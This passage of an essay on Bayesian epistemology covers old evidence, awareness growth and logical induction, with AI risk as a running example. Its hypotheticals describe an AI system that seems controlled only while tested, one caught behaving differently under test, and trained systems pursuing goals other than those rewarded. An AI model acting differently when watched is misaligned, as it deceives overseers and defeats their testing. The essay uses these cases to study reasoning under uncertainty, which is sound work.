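The weak point is the phrase "whether or not H is true". Jeffrey needs to assume that learning that H gives some definite figure, without knowing which, would not make the physicist more doubtful of H. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be wrong. Definite predictions are a good reason to investigate a theory, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

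Sprenger also reports two objections from the philosopher John Earman. Suppose the physicist thinks beforehand that H is as likely to entail E as to entail that E is false. Jeffrey's assumption then requires the discovery to at least double her credence in H, which is impossible if she started above 0.5. Another version of Jeffrey's account assumes she is certain from the start that either H entails E or H entails that E is false. Einstein had no reason to be certain of this. Even his published explanation was incomplete, as he noted, because he had not proved that his solution of the equations was the only one that fitted the conditions.

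Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replace these assumptions with comparisons. They consider whether H adequately explains E, which need not involve entailment, and whether H's best rival does. They assume that H is more probable if only H explains E than if neither does or only the rival does. They also assume that if both explain E, H is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. It follows that learning that H explains E makes H more probable.

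Each comparison sounds reasonable, but Eva and Hartmann (2019) point out in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that together they still allow H to become less probable when someone learns that H explains E and its rival does not. The credences below are an example.

| Which hypothesis explains E | Credence that this is the case | Credence in H if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Only H | 0.1 | 0.3 |
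| Only the rival | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall credence in H is 0.41. Learning that H alone explains E would lower it to 0.3, when it should surely go up.

Eva and Hartmann repair this by requiring H to be equally probable in the "both" and "neither" cases, but they prefer a simpler model. In their view, general relativity gained so much because no serious competitor could account for Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier had suggested an unseen planet, Vulcan, and the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had suggested a ring of particles around the Sun, but neither was a serious competitor by 1915. So in their model, the physicist becomes more confident that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. Suppose her credence in H is 0.6 if H is the only such hypothesis and 0.1 if it isn't. If her credence that H is the only one rises from 0.2 to 0.8, her credence in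 H rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

This model makes few assumptions, and they are hard to dispute. But the physicist still has to do most of the justifying, now for 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.2. Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that whether scientists hold such credences at all is an empirical question.

### What the credence would have been without the fact

From the 1980s, the philosopher Colin Howson defended a different reply, which measures how strongly E supports H by how much E would raise a person's credence in H if they did not already know E. This is easy to work out for a series of coin tosses, because each hypothesis about the coin fixes how probable the series was, but it is much harder for most facts. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whom Eva and Hartmann quote, noted that without knowing E, people might never have thought of H. Knowing E might also once have saved the person's life,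 in which case without it they would be dead and have no credences.

Pregel describes the same difficulty for Mercury. Astronomers did further work because of the shift, and it isn't clear which of the results a physicist should forget along with it. Using the beliefs physicists held before 1859 would exclude all of those results, but those beliefs were nothing like Einstein's in 1915. Van Fraassen (1988) adds in *The problem of old evidence* that if astronomers had not noticed the shift for another half-century, nineteenth-century science must have been very different, and we can't say how physicists in that history would have received Einstein's theory.

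Van Fraassen thinks that Garber's approach has the same problem. Garber's one condition does not ensure that "H entails E" means entailment, since "H and E" also satisfies it. A natural further condition is that a person must be certain that H entails E if nothing they could learn would make them give any credence to H being true without E. But someone already certain of E meets this description for every hypothesis, so the condition would require them to be certain that every hypothesis entails E before they had discovered any entailment. The condition works only if it also covers states of opinion in which E is uncertain, and then we again need to know what the person would have believed without being certain of E.

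Sprenger combines Garber's idea with Howson's. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know all the observations, and who can still discover that H entails E. He assumes that if H is false, whether it entails E has no bearing on how likely E is. For example, if we know that Steven has cancelled his ski trip, learning that he would have bought a winter jacket for it gives us no reason to change our credence that he will buy one.

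Sprenger's approach can produce the same 0.6 and 0.2 without Jeffrey's assumption. Suppose a physicist who does not know about Mercury's shift gives H a credence of 1/9. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that H entails the shift, whether or not H is true. Her credence in the shift is 1 if H is true and entails it, and 1/6 otherwise.

1. She learns that the shift is real. Her credence in H rises from 1/9 to 1/5, because H might have entailed it.
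2. Her credence that H entails the shift is now 0.6 if H is true and still 0.2 if H is false. If H is true, an entailment would explain why the shift occurred, so she has more reason to suspect one.
3. She discovers the entailment, and her credence in H rises from 0.2 to about 0.43.

Sprenger's theorem also requires that E not be too probable if H is true but doesn't entail E, in cases where H is less likely to entail E if H is true than if H is false. Eva and Hartmann see no general reason to accept this requirement, since a person may have excellent separate grounds for expecting E.

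Pregel's main objection is that Sprenger has found "an elegant solution to the wrong problem", because Einstein already knew about the shift and the imagined scientist does not. One could reply that Einstein's actual credences were like those of the imagined scientist after she learns of the shift. Pregel answers that the old problem then returns, since discovering the entailment cannot raise an actual credence in H. But Pregel derives this for a reasoner who is already certain of every entailment, and the physicist in the example isn't. After step 1 she is certain of the shift, and discovering the entailment still raises her credence in H from 0.2 to 0.43. The more serious worry is how anyone could know that 1/9 and 1/6 are the right starting numbers.

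### Connections weaker than entailment

General relativity entails Mercury's shift, but many arguments offer only an explanation that makes a fact likely. Hartmann and Fitelson, like Sprenger, meant their results to cover such arguments. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that the results don't cover them.

Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer, and they discover that smoking explains lung cancer. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those frequencies had already fixed their credence that the patient smokes, and learning that smoking explains the disease gives them no reason to change it. If they are learning the frequencies for the first time, they have new evidence, so this isn't a case of old evidence changing their credence.

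Kinney then considers a case without frequencies. Someone stores two materials together for the first and only time, and the warehouse catches fire. Later, chemists hypothesize that these materials will probably start a fire when close together. The old fire seems to support the hypothesis. To get this result, Hartmann and Fitelson must assume that the hypothesis is more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false. Kinney sees no justification for this assumption when there are no similar events to compare. Nor can we assume that true hypotheses generally explain more, since economists use a model by Harold Hotelling to explain why similar shops cluster together, even though its customers live in a one-dimensional world.

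Kinney agrees that the fire supports the hypothesis and concludes that standard Bayesian theory is missing something. A Bayesian might reply that the fire supports the hypothesis simply because it was likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely otherwise.

### Whether there was ever a problem

Some Bayesians think this reply is enough for old evidence in general. Howson came to this view late in his career. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), he argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, and that the work of the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz already contained a standard Bayesian solution. According to Eva and Hartmann, Howson also gave up his own earlier proposal in favour of "objective" Bayesianism. On that view, the available information determines which probabilities are correct, so they do not depend on what a particular person believes.

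Wagenmakers, in *Rosenkrantz on Severity and the Problem of Old Evidence*, agrees completely with Rosenkrantz's treatment. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, likewise say it is "simply incorrect" that Bayesian analysis gives no weight to old evidence.

They are right about how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis once we understand the connection between the two. In the physicist's case, H entails the shift, so the shift is certain if H is true. It has probability 1/6 if H is false, so it is six times as probable if H is true. Her original odds on H were 1 to 8, so they become 6 to 8, which is a probability of 0.43 again. It makes no difference when she learned about the shift.

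But this calculation uses the entailment from the start. Before the physicist discovered it, she thought the shift was only twice as probable if H was true (1/3 against 1/6), which is why her credence in H was 0.2. Standard Bayesian theory gives a factor of six because it assumes that she already sees the entailment. To describe how she learns that the factor is six and not two, we still need something like Garber's model. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what credence to hold after hearing a good argument, since both methods give 0.43. But Garber's model starts from the credences she holds while she is certain of E, whereas the odds calculation starts from those she would have held if she had not known E.

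### Evolution as evidence about AI systems

Ana has known for years that natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, and that many people use contraception. Tom tells her about a newer hypothesis that an AI system trained to score well on some measure will often end up pursuing something else when its circumstances change. He argues that evolution is a precedent. Selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who want things like sex and sweet food, which used to go along with having descendants. In that loose sense, people do not pursue evolution's "goal". Training also rewards results, so it too might produce systems that want whatever usually went along with those results.

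Tom has given Ana a reason to think that facts she already knew about human beings are evidence for a hypothesis about machines. The connection is much weaker than the one between general relativity and Mercury's orbit, because the hypothesis about AI entails nothing about contraception. The connection depends on a more general claim, that selecting for results tends to produce agents that want something other than those results. If that claim is true, people's use of contraception is unsurprising and the hypothesis about AI is likely to be true.

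Suppose Ana initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2. She thinks the comparison would survive careful checking with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If it survives her check, she should raise her probability for the hypothesis to 0.43. But she may doubt that the comparison would have only a 0.2 chance of surviving if the hypothesis were false. People can find a parallel in nature for almost any claim about AI, and a parallel could hold in many respects even if trained systems turned out differently. Developers can test a system, change what they reward and train it again, and nobody did that for our ancestors. If she changes that chance to 0.5, she should raise her probability for the hypothesis only to 0.23.

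Kinney's warehouse is a close comparison. Natural selection has shaped millions of species, but as far as we know only humans can think about having descendants as a goal and decide against it. So Ana can't look up how often selection produces creatures that do this, and she has to base her two numbers on her judgement of how similar evolution and training are.

Ana could also count the same support twice. Garber points out that a hypothesis constructed to account for a fact gains no support from doing so, because the person who constructed it already took the fact into account when they first gave it a credence. This applies to anyone who arrived at the hypothesis about AI by thinking about evolution. It might not apply to Ana if she reached 0.2 without thinking about evolution, but she should still ask whether someone designed the hypothesis to fit the facts about evolution.

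Mortera and Thompson show why this matters with a hypothetical murder case, closely based on a real one. The defendant says that he only witnessed the stabbing and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". A DNA profile from the scene turns out to be very rare in most populations but much more common among Samoans. The match supports his story if he told it before he could have known this, but if he had already seen the DNA report, he may have invented the story to fit it. In their model, a guilty defendant is certain to blame a Samoan if he knows about such a report, and does so with probability 0.05 if he doesn't. The DNA is the same in both cases, but a false story is much more likely to match it if he has seen the report. In the same way, if Tom's hypothesis was designed to fit evolution, Ana should expect the comparison to look good even if the hypothesis is false, which brings her 0.2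 closer to 0.6.

Testimony can lead someone to count the same fact twice. If Ana had already raised her credence because a researcher was worried, and the researcher was worried because of evolution, then Tom's argument would justify a smaller increase than it seems to. She could also double count by raising her credence to 0.43 because of the argument, then raising it again because she thinks contraception is itself evidence for the hypothesis. If the physicist made the same mistake with Mercury's shift, she would multiply her odds by six a second time and end with a credence of 0.82.

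Finally, contraception and the taste for sweet food come from the same evolutionary history. Once Ana has taken into account that people often want things other than descendants, each further example should change her estimate less than the first did.

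## When an argument raises a possibility not considered before

An argument about AI can describe a possibility its hearer had never considered. The hearer has no credence in it yet, so they need to form one, and they may have to change their other credences to make room. Physicists in Le Verrier's day likewise had no credence in general relativity, because nobody had thought of it. The physicist who discovered that a theory entails Mercury's shift was in a different position, because they already had a credence in that theory.

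### Why conditionalization cannot add a hypothesis

Conditionalization deletes possibilities and scales up the credences in those that are left, but it has no step for adding one. If we give a hypothesis nobody has thought of a credence of 0, it stays at 0 forever. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) gives the short proof. The credence in "H and E" can't be higher than the credence in H, so if Cr(H) is 0, then the new credence in H after learning E, Cr(H and E)/Cr(E), is 0 too. Physicists who started general relativity at 0 could have watched all its predictions come true without becoming any more confident in it. They also couldn't have started it higher if their credences in the theories they knew about already added up to 1.

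A credence of 0 also misdescribes someone who hasn't thought of a possibility. As Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a person who gives an event probability 0 is certain that it won't happen and would be willing to bet everything they own against it. A person who has never thought of the event has no opinion about it.

Awareness growth comes in two main forms, which Steele and Stefánsson (2021) illustrate in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* with a trip to the cinema. Suppose you know that tonight's film will be in French or German and that it will be a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. If you then realise that the language might be easy or hard to follow, this is a refinement, because it splits possibilities you already had. If you realise instead that the film might be a drama, this is an expansion, because it adds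 possibilities outside the original four.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for both forms. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility and learns nothing else, the ratios between their old credences should stay the same. If Cr stands for the old credences and Cr⁺ for the new ones, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

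Cr⁺(A)/Cr⁺(B) = Cr(A)/Cr(B).

The rule gets its name because it reverses conditionalization, adding possibilities and scaling down the credences in the old ones. Under the rule, if you thought German twice as likely as French, you should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so their credences must add up to 1. The ratios can then stay the same only if the credences do too.

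Suppose Ana's sister Ruth has considered three futures: advanced AI never arrives, it arrives and stays controlled, or it arrives and someone misuses it catastrophically. Tom describes a fourth, in which a system appears controlled only while people are testing it. He doesn't report that any such system exists. Ruth thinks it over and gives this possibility a credence of 0.1.

| | Before | Treated as an expansion | Treated as a refinement |
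|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Arrives and stays controlled | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Is catastrophically misused | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Only appears controlled while tested | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the expansion, the three old possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions. In the refinement, Tom's scenario was a hidden part of "stays controlled", so it takes credence only from that possibility's 0.4. The right treatment depends on which of two things Ruth meant by "controlled", though she may never have distinguished them. If she meant that systems pass their tests and nobody notices a problem, "stays controlled" already included the scenario. If she meant that systems really do what people want, none of her three possibilities included it.

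If Ruth counts Tom's scenario as a disaster, her credence in some kind of disaster roughly doubles on either treatment, from 0.1 to 0.19 or 0.2. But the expansion also raises her credence that advanced AI will arrive at all from 0.5 to 0.55, though Tom gave her no reason to think so.

### The singer in the shower

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) shows that this kind of problem is general. In the paper's example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

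Reverse Bayesianism now leaves no room for that person:

1. "Landlord" and "tenant" had equal credences, so they must stay equal. They still cover every possibility you have thought of, so each stays at 0.5.
2. "Landlord" and "Bob" also had equal credences, so Bob stays at 0.5 too.
3. Bob then takes up all the credence in "tenant", and the other tenant gets 0.

It seems more sensible to lower your credences in the landlord and Bob equally, say to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. Your credence that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

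Applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities, which here are the landlord and Bob, doesn't fix it, as Mahtani's other example shows. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose credence. But if you kept heads and the lion equal, as the rule requires, you would have to lower both, and hearing about an engraving would make you think a fair coin was more likely to land tails.

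The old credences have the same pattern in both cases, but the right responses differ, so no rule based only on those credences can get both right. Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like a shared flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference must come from something else in their state of mind.

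Ruth's case looks more like the coin. How AI systems behave under testing seems to have little to do with whether they arrive, so she could keep "never arrives" at 0.5, as with heads, and lower only the probabilities of the other outcomes. If she keeps "stays controlled" four times as likely as misuse, their probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.08, which match neither column of the table.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the process into two stages. The person first works out how their old statements correspond to statements in the enlarged set, then extends their credences using a version of Reverse Bayesianism that takes the first stage into account. Ruth would have to settle what "controlled" had meant before extending her credences. Roussos is right to locate the difficulty in the first stage, but his formal model leaves open how people should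 match old statements to new ones. He also proposes that they do so conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the new possibility has not affected. This gives Ruth some guidance if she had reasons for her old categories, but less if she had never thought about them.

### When the new possibility is relevant to the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones look compared with each other. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now find an affair less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, because warm friends plan parties together. It would be strange to call this change in the ratio irrational.

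The same thing can happen in a refinement. When you notice that the film's language may be easy or hard, you also realize that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will probably choose something easy. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to you. Ruth might similarly reason that if companies couldn't trust their tests, governments would be more likely to stop them from building advanced AI. That would raise the probability she gives to "never arrives" relative to her other possibilities.

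A defender of Reverse Bayesianism could say that in these cases the person's awareness first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and the person then learns something that changes the ratios. This is a good description when a speaker also reports a fact. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) treats learning something one had never thought of as two successive updates, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) likewise combines Reverse Bayesianism with ordinary conditionalization. Suppose Tom adds that a company has caught one of its systems behaving differently under test, and Ruth thinks this report is three times as likely if his scenario is true as it is under any of her other possibilities. Conditionalizing on the report then raises her probability for the scenario from 0.1, its value after the expansion, to 0.25.

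But the friend who mentions a surprise party reports nothing. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the supposed second step would then be spontaneous learning with nothing to justify it. They think the new possibility supplies a missing link in reasoning the person could already have mostly done. In their view, no clear line separates the credences that a growth in awareness affects from those it leaves unchanged, so no general rule can determine which to hold fixed.

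### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

All these repairs assume that Ruth had set aside no credence for possibilities she hadn't considered. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory never allowed that assumption. If the possibilities someone has in mind don't cover everything, coherence requires a credence in the remainder, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis ("none of the above"). Every growth in awareness is then a refinement, because an apparently new possibility was always part of the catch-all. On this view, Ruth should have included "advanced AI arrives and something else happens". Had she given 0.5 to "never arrives", 0.28 to "stays controlled", 0.07 to misuse and 0.15 to something else, she could have taken 0.1 for Tom's scenario out of the 0.15 and left her other credences unchanged.

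Critics object that nobody can sensibly choose a credence for a hypothesis without knowing what it says. De Canson answers with the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can judge that the book may well be something else without being able to name another genre. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can expect that nobody has yet formulated the true theory. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, such as when someone has to choose between two theories of fundamental physics without understanding either.

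These examples show that a credence in a catch-all can rest on evidence. Steele and Stefánsson still doubt that rationality requires everyone to have one, because defining "everything else" seems to require a grasp of the full range of possibilities, which the person lacks. The approach also does little for Ruth if she started with credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If Tom's scenario lay outside those three possibilities, she had in effect given the catch-all a credence of 0, so every part of it must also have a credence of 0.

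### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Another approach is to work out what the arguments for conditionalization imply when awareness grows. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew does this for six of them and gets three different answers.

Some arguments for conditionalizing compare plans for responding to evidence. Before any evidence arrives, you can list what you might learn, plan a response to each item and calculate which plan you expect to do best. In expectation, conditionalizing always does at least as well as any other plan. But you can't list the possibilities you might become aware of, because listing them would make you aware of them. That means you can't compare plans for responding to them, so these arguments don't rule out any new credences.

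According to other arguments, your present credences must be a weighted average of those you might come to have. This rules out very little. Someone who gives 1/2 to "Jan is on the left" could plan to drop to 5/12 if they learn to tell socialists from communists, and to rise to 7/12 if they learn to tell social conservatives from fiscal ones. Neither change makes sense, but the requirement allows both because 1/2 is the average of 5/12 and 7/12. For any change a person actually makes, we can invent another that would have balanced it.

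The remaining arguments use your old credences to calculate which new ones would do best in expectation. In a refinement, the old credences do best, so you shouldn't change any you already had. In an expansion, the old credences can't be used this way because they don't cover all the possibilities.

Pettigrew thinks the answer for refinements is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then discover there are two quite different kinds of liberal. You could reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four positions, because that is how you would have divided your credence if you had known about all four from the start. This would raise your credence in "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2.

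He concludes that old credences bind people only as long as they still see the world through them. A new possibility can make someone step back from some of their credences, typically when they realise they would have formed different ones had they known about it from the start. The effect is usually local, so learning about a new kind of liberal need not change your view of how many white rhinos are left.

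A drawback of this view is that it permits some changes of mind made on a whim. Pettigrew accepts that a person may step back and adopt different credences without any new possibility or evidence, provided the new credences are also a rational response to the evidence. Anyone who thinks Ana may not change her mind about her neighbour just because she feels like it will want a stricter account of when stepping back is legitimate.

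### How much credence a story can earn

Tom can therefore rationally change Ruth's credences by describing a scenario, but these rules don't determine whether her credence in that scenario should be 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) calls this a key limitation of Karni and Vierø's model and adds an assumption to narrow the choice.

Schipper shows that the gap can matter even to someone who follows Reverse Bayesianism and has only slight doubts about her initial credence. Suppose she is 90% confident that the right credence in some claim is 1/2 and 10% confident that it is 2/3, and she adopts whichever she trusts more. She then becomes aware of a new distinction. There are ten ways to extend the first option to cover it, and each gets 9% of her confidence. She considers only one way to extend the second, and it gets the full 10%, so she switches to 2/3. If she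 averaged over the options instead of adopting a single one, she would stay at about 0.52 throughout.

Ruth has some reason to take a new scenario seriously, but not one that would let anyone with a good imagination raise her estimate as far as they liked. At her original credences, she would pay $50, $40 and $10 for three tickets, one for each of her three futures. Each ticket pays $100 if its future comes about. If one of the three does, she gets her $100 back. If Tom's scenario lies outside all three and comes true, she loses it all. So she can lose but can't gain, which Pettigrew regards as a fault, though a less serious one than a guaranteed loss. This counts against giving 0 to a scenario she can't rule out, but a credence of one in a million would be enough to avoid the fault.

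Adding detail to a scenario doesn't justify giving it more credence. If Tom goes on to describe five ways a system could fool its testers, he is dividing up his own scenario, and its credence has to be split among the five. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by the economists Ahn and Ergin, in which the probabilities of the parts can add up to more than the original probability of the whole. Someone who reasons that way will become more worried with each new version of the same story.

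In the example of Jan's politics, splitting "liberal" in two raised its total probability, which was reasonable only because the original thirds came from counting the options. If Ruth had better grounds for her 0.4, she has no reason to recount whenever Tom thinks of another disaster. If she did count options, someone else could lower her estimate just as easily by describing five ways for AI to stay controlled, so her answer would depend on which scenarios people chose to describe to her.

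She does better to ask what credence she would have given the scenario if she had thought of it at the start, knowing everything else she knows. She knows that people often behave better when watched, and that a test shows only how a system behaves during the test. Both facts give Tom's scenario some support. If he had said that the first advanced system would turn on its makers on a particular date, nothing she knows would have favoured that day over any other, however well he told it. The question won't give her an exact number, and a friend who knew the same things might settle on 0.03 where she settles on 0.1.

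## Probabilities for statements not yet proved or refuted

A student unsure about Peirce's law can check it with a four-row truth table. Most mathematical questions take longer to settle, and people need a credence in the meantime. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They could not use probability theory to work out by how much, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they believe.

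Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the more practical case of a program that has to decide whether to cooperate with another program whose source code it can read. It can search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, but if it has to answer before it finds one, it needs a credence. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. Hacking's relaxed standard helps once someone has ruled a possibility out, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open what credences to hold while a connection is only suspected.

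### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

A coherent reasoner gives credence 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every statement that arithmetic refutes. No computer program can do this, however long it runs. Suppose a program called Oracle could take any statement of arithmetic and return a credence in it. We could then write another program, called Contrary, that does the following:

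1. It writes out the statement "Contrary prints yes". (Programmers have a standard trick for letting a program refer to its own code.)
2. It runs Oracle on that statement.
3. It prints "no" if Oracle returns more than 0.5, and "yes" otherwise.

Contrary always finishes, so anyone can prove or refute the statement by running Contrary. The statement is refutable if Oracle returns more than 0.5 and provable if Oracle returns 0.5 or less, so Oracle's credence is on the wrong side of the threshold in both cases.

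A program can still be coherent about the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", which it can check with truth tables, and treat everything else about arithmetic as something to learn.

### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

The natural way to learn it is by conditionalization. We give the program fixed starting credences that respect the simple rules, and it conditionalizes whenever someone proves a theorem. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski shows what can go wrong if someone else, whom Demski calls a troll, chooses which theorems to prove. The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

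Let x be a statement that nobody has proved or refuted, and suppose the program gives it a credence of 0.5. The troll looks for a theorem t to which the program gives a credence of at most 0.5 when it assumes x is true. Such a theorem always exists because Contrary's trick works just as well against credences that assume x. In this example, the program gives t a credence of 0.4 whether it assumes x is true or false.

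| | t is true | t is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| x is false | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The troll now proves "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is one, but withholds the stronger theorem t. The program deletes the top right cell and scales up the rest, so its credence in x falls from 0.5 to 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. If the troll had proved t itself, the program would have deleted the whole right-hand column, and its credence in x would have stayed at 0.5.

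Each such theorem at least halves the odds on x, and the troll can always find another. Ten of them lower the program's probability for x from 0.5 to below 0.001. The troll can then look for theorems t that seem unlikely if x is false, prove "if not x, then t" for each, and raise the probability above 0.999 with another twenty or so. It can repeat this forever without saying anything false. Demski suggests a milder case from real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom.

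Few mathematicians face a troll who chooses proofs to mislead them. Demski is more concerned that a reasoner searching for proofs on its own might happen to find them in a misleading order. It could then become almost certain of a statement that it later refutes.

In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski sketches a proof that a reasoner can't protect itself by predicting what the troll will do. The troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic and proves "if x, then t" for each, where x is a statement that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. The reasoner's credence in x then falls to the probability it had given to x and all those theorems being true together. If that probability stayed above zero, a computer drawing statements at random according to the reasoner's credences would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which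 is known to be impossible. So the credence in x shrinks towards zero even if the reasoner could have listed the troll's theorems in advance.

Demski had hoped to do better by having the reasoner conditionalize on the fact that a theorem is provable, instead of on the theorem itself. That version is also vulnerable, and Demski later called the choice of that version "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (GLS is a logic of provability).

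Sam Eisenstat found a way to limit how far the troll can move the reasoner's credences, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The reasoner models the truth as a lottery in which every statement has some chance of being drawn. Statements are drawn one after another, skipping any that contradicts the earlier ones by the simple rules, and each one drawn is declared true. The reasoner's credence in x is the chance that x eventually comes up. When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner conditionalizes on that theorem having come up at that point in the sequence. If x has a chance of 0.01 in the lottery, then until something settles x, there is always a chance of at least 0.01 that it comes up next, so the troll can't push the credence in x below 0.01. The chance of "not x" sets a ceiling in the same way. Eisenstat also proved that the credences converge, and that their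 limits depend only on which theorems the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order.

This protection is weak for most statements. The chances in the lottery add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a chance of 0.01 or more. As a reader commented on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the probabilities of all but finitely many statements can still swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The reasoner also learns poorly, because it notices only connections that follow from the simple rules. A million computed digits of π would not teach it that about a tenth of them are 7s.

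### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, does learn such patterns. It replaces conditionalization with a market, which works as follows:

1. **Shares.** Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's credence, so a price of 30 cents is a credence of 0.3.
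2. **Theorems.** A slow process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell that day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. **Valuation.** We value a trader's holdings in every world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out by the simple rules.
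5. **The criterion.** A trader exploits the market if its worth never falls below some fixed level in any of these worlds, but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor can't let this happen, so it has to raise the price.

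A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. Ana loses money in much the same way because of her credences in Tom's premises and conclusion.

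The criterion is a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books, since it applies only to strategies that an efficient program could carry out. It also allows limited losses, so a bookmaker who takes $30 from the logic student once has not exploited her in this sense.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm adds more traders to a list and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then finds prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. Suppose only two traders trade a certain share. One orders 30 × (0.10 − price) shares and the other orders 10 × (0.30 − price), where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.15, the first sells 1.5 shares and the second buys 1.5, so the orders cancel and 0.15 becomes the credence. If the second trader keeps losing money until it reaches its limit and drops out,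 the price moves to 0.10.

For this to work, a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. One example is a trader that deals in the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents". If it bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, it neither buys nor sells at some price near 50 cents.

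### What the prices are sure to do eventually

Consider the statements "this digit of π is a 7" for a series of digits so far along that the theorem list takes a very long time to reach each one. Suppose no efficient method can identify digits that are more or less likely than average to be 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for these statements then approach 0.1. If the prices kept returning to 0.15, a trader could sell at that price, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and make 5 cents a share on average. The price of each statement goes to 0 or 1 once the theorem list shows whether that digit is a 7.

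Prices can also approach 1 long before a proof appears. A program might always print 0, 1 or 2 even though arithmetic cannot prove that it does so for every input. Someone could prove it for any single input by running the program, but that might take centuries. The statement for each input is quick to write down, so a logical inductor eventually prices the nth statement near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

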